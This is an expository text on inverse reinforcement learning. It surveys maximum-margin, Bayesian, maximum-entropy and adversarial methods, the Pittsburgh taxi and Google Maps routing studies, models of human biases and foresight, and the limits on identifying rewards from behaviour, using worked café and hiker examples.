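The café example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the observer watches for another 20 mornings, and Ana goes to each café ten times. Each walk to the near café exactly cancels the evidence from a walk to the far one, so his probability that she prefers the far café's coffee stays at 0.982. But that hypothesis predicts about 18 far walks out of 20, and the other predicts about 2, so both are clearly wrong. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, so he has to check separately whether any of them predicts what she does.

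### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Most real problems have too many possible rewards to list, so researchers often describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or action. For a driver, the features might include minutes on the road, miles of motorway and number of left turns, and the task is to estimate how much each one matters to her. Many sets of weights usually fit her behaviour, so each method needs some way of choosing between them.

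In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts perfectly, and looked for rewards that would make her behaviour the best possible. A reward of zero for everything always passes this test, because every action is then equally good. They therefore preferred rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. Ruiz-Serra and Harré describe the method as adding up how much better the observed action is than the next best one in every state, then subtracting a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours simple explanations.

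Suppose Ana always walks to the far café, and the coffee at each café must be worth between −10 and 10 to her. Any reward that makes the far café's coffee worth at least 2 more than the near one's would explain her choice. If λ is below 1, the method gives the far café's coffee a value of 10 and the near one's a value of −10. If λ is above 1, it gives them values exactly 2 apart. With so little evidence, the estimate depends almost entirely on the penalty.

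Maximum margin also works badly when people make mistakes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that there may be no reward that makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. If Ana goes to the near café even one morning in five, her choices are optimal only if she is indifferent between the two cafés, and then there is no margin to maximise.

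In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed instead a way to match a person's performance without working out what she wants. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then a person's total reward depends only on her feature counts, meaning how much of each feature she accumulates. Suppose a driver averages 6 miles of motorway and 3 left turns a trip. If the list of features includes everything she cares about, a self-driving car with the same averages will do as well as she does by her own standards, whether she hates left turns or doesn't mind them. Ziebart and colleagues add that many policies can produce the same counts, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing between them.

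*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives every possible reward a probability, as in the café calculation. The method assumes the person is trying to maximise her reward and her policy stays the same over time. The probability of a record of behaviour is then the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. The observer also has to choose a prior, which is how likely he thinks each reward is before seeing anything. If he expects most situations to matter little to the person, he can use a prior that puts most of its weight near zero. For a task with a goal, such as reaching a treasure chest, he can use one that makes a few high rewards and many low ones likely.

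Ramachandran and Amir can't check every reward, so their program moves through the possibilities in small random steps, accepting or rejecting each step so that it spends more time among the more probable rewards. The collected samples approximate the full distribution. They also prove that Ng and Russell's maximum margin method is a special case of their own. If the person's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it, maximum margin picks the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

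In their experiments, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. The experiments used computer programs in place of people, and the researchers chose the programs' rewards, so they could measure the error directly. This isn't possible with real people because their true rewards are unknown.

### Maximum causal entropy

The most influential of the standard methods combines feature matching with the softmax. Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008, and Ziebart extended it in 2010 to situations where chance affects what happens next. Among all the policies that match the person's feature counts, the method picks the one that is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing about her that the data don't require. In the notation of Rawat and Rust, with the discount factor written as γ, the problem is to choose the policy π that maximises

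H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] = the person's average discounted feature counts.

H is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the person's choices are, and f(sₜ, aₜ) is the list of features at step t. The solution is a softmax policy whose estimated reward is the sum of the features weighted by θ. It also makes the observed behaviour most likely, among softmax policies with a reward of this form.

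To find the weights, a computer starts with a guess and repeats three steps:

1. Working backwards from the future, compute the value of every action under the current weights, and so the policy.
2. Working forwards from the start, compute the feature counts that this policy would produce on average.
3. Change the weights in proportion to the observed counts minus the expected ones.

The difference in the third step is the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to make the observed behaviour more likely. If the person takes more motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The loop stops when the two sets of counts match.

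Suppose Ana goes to the far café on 8 mornings out of 10, and the only unknown is how much more she values its coffee than the near café's. If the first guess is that she values them equally, the model predicts that she will go there on 12% of mornings. She actually goes on 80%, so the estimate rises to about 3.4, because a gap of that size, less the 2 units of extra effort, gives a probability of 80%. The observer would get the same estimate from 8,000 mornings out of 10,000, although he should be far more confident in it. A Bayesian method also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which is probably worth the extra computation when data are scarce and the decision is important.

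The two methods can also predict different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver with three equally good routes. One starts on its own road, while the other two share a road before splitting. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model used in Bayesian IRL gives each of the two roads at the first junction a probability of one half, so the routes that share a road get a quarter each. It can also give different probabilities for the same routes on the way back, which seems wrong. But one third each only makes sense if the routes really are different. If two of them differ by a single side street, most drivers would probably think of them as one.

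The 2010 version corrects a problem in how the 2008 method treats luck. Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 2, or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 4. Both are worth 2 on average. The 2008 formula weights each outcome by the exponential of its reward, which gives the chance of winning 4 a lot of weight, so it predicts that the person will gamble 79% of the time. The 2010 version uses causal entropy, which counts the randomness in the person's choices but not in the outcomes, so it predicts 50%. The two versions agree for road networks, where each turn reliably leads to the same road.

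In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) question whether either kind of likelihood is the right basis for learning from imperfect people. They argue that likelihood-based methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best thing to do. They instead set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep every reward that respects all the limits. If Ana always goes to the far café, and this is at most half a unit worse for her than her best option, then its coffee must be worth at least 1.5 more to her than the near café's. Each additional person can only narrow the range of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases a maximum entropy estimate remains wrong by a fixed amount while their own range closes in on the right rewards.

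This avoids assuming a particular pattern of mistakes, but someone still has to supply the limits. If one person's limit is too low, the method can rule out her true reward.

### Adversarial methods and rewards that don't transfer

The original form of maximum causal entropy needs a complete list of states and a model of how each action changes them. This is manageable for roads but much harder for a robot arm. Adversarial methods avoid this requirement by training two programs against each other. One acts, and the other, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish its behaviour from the human's. The discriminator's score serves as the acting program's reward, and the acting program improves until the discriminator can no longer tell the two behaviours apart.

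Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. Rawat and Rust explain that its rewards may fail in a new setting because the discriminator's score depends on how often the human and the program reach each situation. That frequency depends on how the world responds to their actions as well as on what the human wants, so the score is out of date if those responses change.

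Fu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2018 with a simulated four-legged ant. When they disabled two of its legs, the ant trained by Ho and Ermon's method failed completely. Their own method separates the reward from a second term meant to absorb the effects of the environment, and an ant retrained with that reward learned to crawl. But they proved that the separation works only when actions have predictable results and the reward depends on the situation, not the action. The second condition fails even for Ana, because walking itself lowers her reward.

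### Mistakes, or reasons that nobody saw?

The softmax has so far described a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Econometricians derived the same formula for a person who never does.

In their version, each action has an additional value that the person can see and the observer can't. For example, Ana might be late for work one morning, or a friend might have texted her from the near café. She adds these unseen values, which economists call shocks, to the usual value of each café and always picks the higher total. Her choices look partly random to the observer, who sees only the usual values. If the shocks are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the softmax. Rawat and Rust write the spread of the shocks as σ, which is 1/β. A low β therefore means that Ana's private reasons vary a lot, whereas in the other version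 it means that she chooses carelessly.

The resemblance extends to choices made over time. A person who expects shocks knows she will learn something useful before each later choice, so she places some value on keeping her options open. In maximum causal entropy, the same extra value appears because the method rewards unpredictable choices. This is why two thirds of the drivers in the three-route example take the road that leads to two routes. Rawat and Rust conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL is almost the same model as dynamic discrete choice with Gumbel shocks. Bayesian IRL is less similar, because it treats random choices as errors but computes the value of each action as if the person would make no errors later.

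The econometric and machine-learning versions predict the same behaviour, but they can lead to opposite advice about helping someone. Suppose an app could commit Ana to the far café every morning. She values the far café at 3 and the near café at 1. Without the app, she goes to the near café 12% of the time.

| Why she sometimes goes to the near café | Average value if she chooses | Average value if the app chooses |
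|---|---|---|
| She makes mistakes | 2.76 | 3.00 |
| She has reasons the observer can't see | 3.13 | 3.00 |

The app helps her if she makes mistakes, but if she has unseen reasons it makes her worse off, because it takes her to the far café on mornings when she had good reason to go elsewhere. The observer can't tell which is true from a record of which café she chose. He would have to find out more about the mornings, for example whether she goes to the near café when it rains. If she does, he can add the weather to his description of the situation and predict some of the choices that looked random.

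There are other interpretations. Taken literally, the entropy formula describes someone who likes being unpredictable, and Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about this for its own sake. They also mention Matějka and McKay (2015), who derive softmax choices from a person for whom learning about her options takes effort, so she learns only part of what she could. She chose sensibly given what she knew, but might have chosen differently if learning had taken no effort, so neither "mistake" nor "private reason" quite describes her choice.

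### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Researchers often test these methods on driving because a map shows the possible routes and satellite positioning records which ones people chose. Ziebart and colleagues collected twelve weeks of data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and estimated a single set of weights on these features for all the drivers. They then used the weights to predict the routes of 7,403 trips held out of the estimate, given where each trip started and ended.

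| Method | Average share of the route's distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action softmax, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

(Rawat and Rust report the 78.8% as the share of paths predicted correctly, but it is an average share of distance.)

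Maximum entropy did best, but assuming that drivers take the fastest route did nearly as well on distance. Most of the 78.8% therefore shows only that taxi drivers prefer faster routes. Only the improvement of 6.4 percentage points over that assumption is evidence that the model learned anything subtler about them.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a far larger study, which used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million adjustable numbers, most of them attached to individual stretches of road. The main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality over a hand-tuned baseline, which started from the predicted travel time and added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

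"Route quality" here means how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For driving worldwide, this rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The 16% and 24% improvements are relative to the baseline, and equal about 7 and 11 percentage points. Exact matching is a strict standard, because a route that differs by one street counts as a failure, but the model still failed to match about half of the drives.

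The researchers also devised a hybrid of these methods, which treats the driver as noisily rational for the next few turns and assumes that she takes the best route after that. With no noisy turns it is essentially maximum margin, with one it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit it is maximum entropy. The hybrid worked best with ten noisy turns, and the researchers suggest that drivers may plan in roughly this way, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest.

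But the differences were small. In nine test cities, with the largest reward function, Bayesian IRL matched 49.9% of drives exactly, maximum entropy 50.1% and the hybrid 50.3%. The hybrid's score had been 45.5% with its simplest reward function, which had 3,900 adjustable numbers. At this scale, a more detailed reward function mattered much more than the choice among the softmax methods.

### Why a correct route is weak evidence of a preference

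Some of that detail clearly isn't about what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch. This improved its predictions, but the reward corrected an error in the map and didn't reflect a preference for gated roads. The researchers acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't match users' actual preferences.

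The trips in the study also came from people using the app's navigation. Some of them presumably took a route because Google Maps had suggested it, so matching their routes would partly measure agreement with an earlier version of the same product. The taxi data have a similar problem. A driver may take the motorway because he prefers it, because his passenger asked him to, or because of how he is paid. A model can correctly predict that he will take the motorway without identifying the reason, but the reason matters for predicting which route he would take on his day off.

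Testing on new trips rules out a model that has only memorised old ones, but not a reward function that mixes preferences with facts about local roads, because those facts are the same in the test. The Google researchers tried the rewards they had learned in one region on trips in another, and accuracy fell. They take this as a sign that preferences differ from place to place, but it could equally mean that the rewards contain local information unrelated to preferences.

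A better test is to change something that matters to people and see whether the estimated preferences predict how they respond. Rawat and Rust cite two studies where this worked, Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026). In each, a model estimated from the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment would change people's behaviour. The equivalent for Google Maps would be to estimate drivers' rewards before a bridge starts charging a toll, then predict how many will take a longer route to avoid it.

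## Allowing for false beliefs, biases and learning

When the observer put the chance that Ana prefers the far café's coffee at 0.881, he assumed that she knew both cafés were open. Suppose he now thinks there is a 50% chance, whatever her tastes, that she believes the near one is closed. If she believes that, she will certainly walk to the far one, so her walk is no evidence about her tastes. With everything else as before (two equally likely hypotheses and β = 1), there are four possibilities:

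| What Ana wants | What she believes about the near café | Probability before the walk | Chance that she walks to the far café | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café's coffee | Open | 25% | 88.1% | 29.4% |
| Prefers the far café's coffee | Closed | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Likes both equally | Open | 25% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| Likes both equally | Closed | 25% | 100% | 33.3% |

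The chance that she prefers the far café's coffee is now only 0.627.

Watching her for longer barely helps. If her belief about the near café stays the same, a second walk raises the probability to 0.637, but after ten walks in a row it falls back to 0.562. Someone who prefers the far café still goes to the near one about one morning in eight, while someone who thinks the near one is shut never does, so an unbroken run of walks to the far café mostly suggests that she thinks the near one is shut. If the observer finds out that she knew it was open, two walks are enough to reach 0.982, as before.

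Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from records of what did happen. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, but dropping it leaves the observer with many more unknowns. In a problem with 10 situations and 2 actions, a person's policy consists of 10 probabilities, one for each situation. A full table of her beliefs about where each action leads from each situation contains 200. Her behaviour can't determine all of those and her tastes as well, so the observer must get some of the information elsewhere.

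One option is to study people whose wants are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving in. By assuming this goal and restricting the form the players' beliefs could take, the researchers could use the players' choices of where to serve to estimate how they thought each serve affected their chances of winning.

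Another option is to keep track of what the person has been able to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) does this for someone at home, using a robot that watches her without interfering. In one scenario, her beliefs differed much less from the robot's estimate of them than from the truth. But the experiment assumed that she noticed everything in view and recognised it as the robot did. This may not hold for Ana, who could walk past an open café without noticing it because she is looking at her phone.

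### Temptation and the doughnut shop

People also make mistakes when they know all the facts. The softmax treats these mistakes as random, but many are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats his lapses as random may predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

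Their own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. The larger k is, the more impatient the person. If k is 1 and a step is a day, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23), so she will plan to wait for the $110 and then change her mind on day 30. Someone with a constant discount factor γ would never do this, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

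Evans and colleagues call a person Sophisticated if she foresees such changes of mind, and Naive if she assumes that her future self will weigh the options as she does now. They imagine a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −5 a step later, while a vegetarian meal is worth nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. The café is two steps past one of the doughnut shops. With k = 1, someone ten steps short of that shop values the doughnut at 0.49 and the meal at 0.86, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, she values the doughnut at 7.5 and the meal at 3. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest path towards the café but stops at the shop and eats a doughnut. Beth, who has similar tastes but is Sophisticated, takes a longer route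 that avoids the shop.

Where Alice ate, taken alone, suggests that she wanted a doughnut, but her route would be odd if she had wanted one from the beginning, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop. It also makes sense if she wanted a doughnut but didn't know that the closer branch was open. Beth might likewise have been on her way to the noodle shop, unaware that it was closed.

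Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town, and had already seen evidence that he preferred the vegetarian café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people had no such information and wrote their own explanations. The three most plausible types of explanation were the same for the model and the judges, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both.

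In the third experiment, the walker ate at the doughnut shop twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, and 27 of 50 judges (54%) thought he did, which is indistinguishable from an even split. The model's figure is a degree of confidence and the judges' figure is a share of people, so the two needn't match even if the model is right. The result does suggest that many people do more than count choices, since counting favours the doughnut shop. As with the food trucks, it can't show that these judges were right, because the walker was invented.

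In this richer model, the observer has to estimate five unknowns: the person's tastes, beliefs, type, impatience and randomness. A few short walks aren't enough to determine all five, so the answer depends on what the observer assumed beforehand. For example, the 59% rises if he initially considers very random behaviour less likely.

### Changing one part of the equation at a time

Psychologists have documented far more biases than these. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, organise some of them around the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation to someone who always chooses well:

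V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the present situation, a is an action and s′ is a situation that may follow. For each action, the person adds the reward to the discounted value of the next situation, and averages this sum over the situations that may follow. The value of the present situation is the highest of these averages. Changing one part of the equation gives a model of a particular kind of irrational person.

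| Part of the equation | Bias | How the person differs from a rational one |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Boltzmann rationality | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Transition probabilities, P | Illusion of control | Thinks the likeliest outcome is more certain than it is |
| Transition probabilities, P | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
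| Reward, r | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to differences between large amounts, and may weigh losses more heavily than gains |
| Adding reward to future value | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting, γ | Myopic discounting | Uses too low a γ |
| Discounting, γ | Limited horizon | Ignores everything more than h steps away |
| Discounting, γ | Hyperbolic discounting | Is especially impatient about the near future |

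Each bias has a setting for its strength. For the illusion of control, the person raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an action has an 80% chance of one outcome and a 20% chance of another, she treats the 80% as 94% when n is 2. When n is 0.1, she treats it as 53%. This is the opposite bias, because she thinks she has hardly any control.

Chan and colleagues tested how well an observer could infer the rewards of people with each bias. They simulated all the people, partly because researchers can't assign someone a bias. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 situations and 2 actions. Three situations carried rewards, each with 4 possible values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated his beliefs by Bayes' rule. His score was the logarithm of the probability he finally assigned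 to the true reward function.

### When a bias reveals more than good sense

When the observer had 30 actions to learn from and knew the exact bias and its strength, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did. Fairly strong optimism revealed the most, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, revealed less than rationality, so the results don't show that a bias usually helps the observer.

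A person's mistakes can reveal how large a reward is. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1, 2 or 3 and the other gives nothing. A rational person always takes the first, so her choices don't reveal whether the reward is 1, 2 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so an observer who sees enough of her choices can work out the reward. Ana's occasional trips to the near café are useful for the same reason. But the observer has to know β, because someone with a β of 2 and a reward of 1 also takes the first option 88% of the time.

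Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation, where a driver's preferences changed her behaviour only if she didn't plan far ahead. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling more slowly than she would like. If she plans far enough ahead, she merges between them however much she cares about speed. If she doesn't, and cares a lot about speed, she tries to overtake the front car and goes off the road.

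The observer had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to speed. He typically ended up giving the right weight a probability of about 50% when the driver planned 3 steps ahead, 44% when she planned 5 steps ahead, and 25%, no better than guessing, when she planned 7. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work in a simulator, but a demonstration that shows what someone wants can still be a terrible example of how to get it.

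### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

The observer in those tests knew exactly how the person was biased, which a real observer never does. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat everyone as Boltzmann-rational instead, his inferences became much worse. In some cases he would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep his initial beliefs.

Watching someone can leave an observer with a less accurate idea of what she wants than not watching. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never notices a larger one further away. An observer who thinks she is Boltzmann-rational assumes that she considered both, so he concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. If he starts by treating all 64 reward functions as equally likely, he gives the true one a probability of 1.6%. Each walk she takes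 to the nearby reward can lower that probability and make him more confident in a wrong answer.

In many cases the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming Boltzmann rationality. It also helped to treat a person with a limited horizon as one with too low a γ, or the reverse. A rough idea of how someone goes wrong may therefore be enough to avoid the worst errors, but learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model of the bias.

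All of this assumes that someone has thought of the bias and written it down, and researchers keep adding to the list. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate what a driver fails to pay attention to. This could matter a great deal, because a driver who passes too close to a cyclist may care about him but not have seen him. They tested the method in real traffic scenes from the company Waymo, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were computer programs.

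### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn from examples how a person makes decisions, instead of listing biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the appeal of this approach with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She underestimated how long the work would take, but an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A machine acting on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

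Data alone can't separate a bias from a preference, so Shah and colleagues had to make assumptions. Their first method assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. For example, he could watch how often Ana leaves too late for trains that she clearly wants to catch, and use what he learns about her planning to interpret her walks to the cafés. Their second method instead assumes that the person is close to rational. It starts with a model of a perfect planner and adjusts the model and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

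Both methods also assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. It would fail if, for example, Ana were careful about trains but careless about coffee.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated people moving around small maps with seven rewarded squares. The simulated people were of twelve kinds: one rational, five with different biases, and a noisy version of each. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, modelled how each person planned. The researchers then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it would collect.

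| How the observer modelled the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned, with known wants in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfectly rational | 67.0% |

Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but it required 8,000 demonstrations, each giving the person's complete policy for one map, which is more data than anyone has about Ana. The neural network was also an imperfect planner. For a rational person, the two learning methods recovered about 87% of the maximum reward, while an exact calculation that assumed rationality recovered 98.1%.

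Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation did very well for most people without noise, even biased ones, but recovered only 8.7% for a Boltzmann-rational person. It averaged 71.9% over all twelve kinds of person, well below both learning methods. An exact calculation that allowed for noise would presumably have done better, so the fairest conclusion may be that learning helps when the observer has no good guess about the person's mistakes.

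Without the assumption of near-rationality, the second method recovered only 2.6% of the maximum reward. One reason is that a person who seeks out a reward behaves exactly like one who does her best to avoid its opposite. Despite its errors about rewards, this version predicted behaviour better. For a rational person, it predicted 72% of her moves on new maps with the same rewards, compared with 64% for the version that started from a rational planner.

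### People who are still finding out what they like

All the models so far describe a person whose way of choosing stays the same. But someone who has just joined a film service may try several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning what she likes, and proves results about two kinds of learner.

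The first is a no-regret learner. Over time, the average gap between what she gets and what she would have got by always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can find out what she likes best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, and his guesses will do almost as well by her standards as her own choices. But he can't reliably find out anything else. If she ends up watching only thrillers, she may dislike every other genre or like them all equally, so he can't tell what to suggest when the thrillers run out.

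The second kind of learner chooses by the softmax, using her current estimates of how much she likes each option, and these estimates gradually approach the truth. In this case the observer can recover how much she likes every option by counting how often she has chosen each one and working backwards through the softmax. With β = 1, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their counts.

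Suppose her real tastes would lead her to choose thrillers 80% of the time and documentaries 20%, a difference in value of 1.39. She doesn't know which she prefers at first, so she picks each genre half the time for her first 20 films. After 40 films she will have watched about 26 thrillers and 14 documentaries, so the observer estimates the difference at 0.62. After 200 films the counts are about 154 and 46, and his estimate is 1.21. The early experiments affect his estimate less as she watches more films, even if he doesn't know when they stopped.

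These results are purely theoretical, and some of the guarantees that Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope for are still conjectures. The second result requires the observer to know β, and he can't estimate the value of an option until she has tried it. The result also assumes that she is discovering tastes she already had. If watching thrillers makes her like thrillers more, her early choices may be accurate evidence of what she wanted at the time.

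### How far ahead people look

A person's foresight can also change from moment to moment. Someone crossing a road may think only about the next car while she is in traffic, and about the rest of the journey once she reaches the pavement. The hybrid method for Google Maps limited the noisy part of planning to ten turns for every driver. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) let the limit vary with the situation and tested the idea on real people.

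They used records of 52 people crossing roads in a simulator and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway. Their method extends the adversarial one that Fu and colleagues tested on the simulated ant. It trains several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 for drivers (2.4 to 4.8 seconds). Each policy uses a learned estimate of the rewards after its last step. Another part of the program sets the weight of each policy in each situation. The table shows how often people took the action that was most likely under each model, in road layouts or traffic that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

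| Model of the person | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed limit for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Limit can change between attempts at the task | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Limit can change with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement for pedestrians came from having a limit at all, while letting the limit vary mattered more for drivers. The full method took at least four times as much computing time as the standard one and still predicted less well than plain copying.

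It is also unclear whether the method measures foresight. Kim and colleagues, who call the inferred limit a proxy, looked for links between it and answers to personality questionnaires. Pedestrians whose limit varied less tended to be more anxious (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive drivers showed a larger change in the limit when they were close to another car, but this measure of change was poorly reproducible when the researchers retrained the model.

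The new method's estimated rewards hardly differed from the standard method's. The average correlation between them was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, close to the correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 between two training runs of the new method on the same data. So the better predictions seem to have come mainly from a better model of how people plan.

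## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Even an observer with unlimited data on what someone does may be unable to work out what she wants. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if such data would single it out, and reward functions almost never are. Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we should expect this, because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what a driver cares about, but an engineer who only wants a car to copy her driving can use any reward function that reproduces it.

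### Differences that don't matter

Suppose an observer estimates that going to the far café is worth 3 to Ana and going to the near one is worth 1. If he added 10 to both numbers, he would predict exactly the same walks. (This is safe as long as she can't change how many rewards she collects. If she could, a bonus on every step would give her a reason to dawdle.)

He could also double both numbers and halve β without changing his predictions, so he has to fix either β or the scale of the rewards himself. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to set β in advance.

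Neither change affects which outcomes Ana prefers, so neither interferes with predicting or helping her. But because of them, an observer can't tell from choices alone whether Ana cares more about coffee than Ruth does.

### Rewards that fit until the road moves

A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have later consequences. Suppose a hiker at a fork can go left to a lake or right to a mill, and then walks home. The left road is worth 0 to her and the right road is worth 1. The walk home is worth 0 either way. An observer might instead suppose that she loves the left road but hates walking home from the lake just as much. If γ is 1, the totals are:

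| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left road | 0 | 5 |
| Walk home from the lake | 0 | −5 |
| Right road | 1 | 1 |
| Walk home from the mill | 0 | 0 |
| Total for going left | 0 | 0 |
| Total for going right | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going left if the left road led to the mill | 0 | 5 |

Both rewards predict that she will go right. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, both predict that she will do so 73% of the time, so watching more of her walks can't show which reward is the true one. But suppose the council reroutes the left road to the mill. The true reward still predicts that she will go right 73% of the time, while the rival predicts that she will go left 98% of the time, because she can now enjoy the left road without the unpleasant walk home.

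The rival is an example of potential shaping. To construct one, the observer attaches any number h(s) to each situation s and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next situation and E is the average over the situations that may follow. In the example, h is 5 at the lake and 0 everywhere else. The hiker gets a bonus on her way to the lake and pays it back when she leaves, so her totals stay the same.

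*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for someone who follows the softmax, two reward functions produce the same policy in a given environment only if they differ by potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with the equivalent result in 2002.

With 10 situations and 2 actions, a reward function consists of 20 numbers, but the person's policy provides only 10 probabilities. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one value of h for each situation. Her choices show how she compares whole courses of action, but not how much of the value comes now rather than later.

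It also matters whether the hiker gets the 5 for taking the left road or for arriving at the lake. If she gets it for arriving at the lake, it would disappear when the council rerouted the road, and the rival would still predict that she goes right. Cao and colleagues cite a proof by Ng and colleagues (1999) that shaping based on where each step actually ends never changes the best policy in any environment. But as long as the left road always leads to the lake, the observer can't tell whether she likes the road or the lake.

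### Watching people in different circumstances

The observer can test the rival explanation by watching what the hiker does after the council reroutes the road. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine her whole reward function, up to a constant. Observing two people with the same reward function but different discount factors can also determine it.

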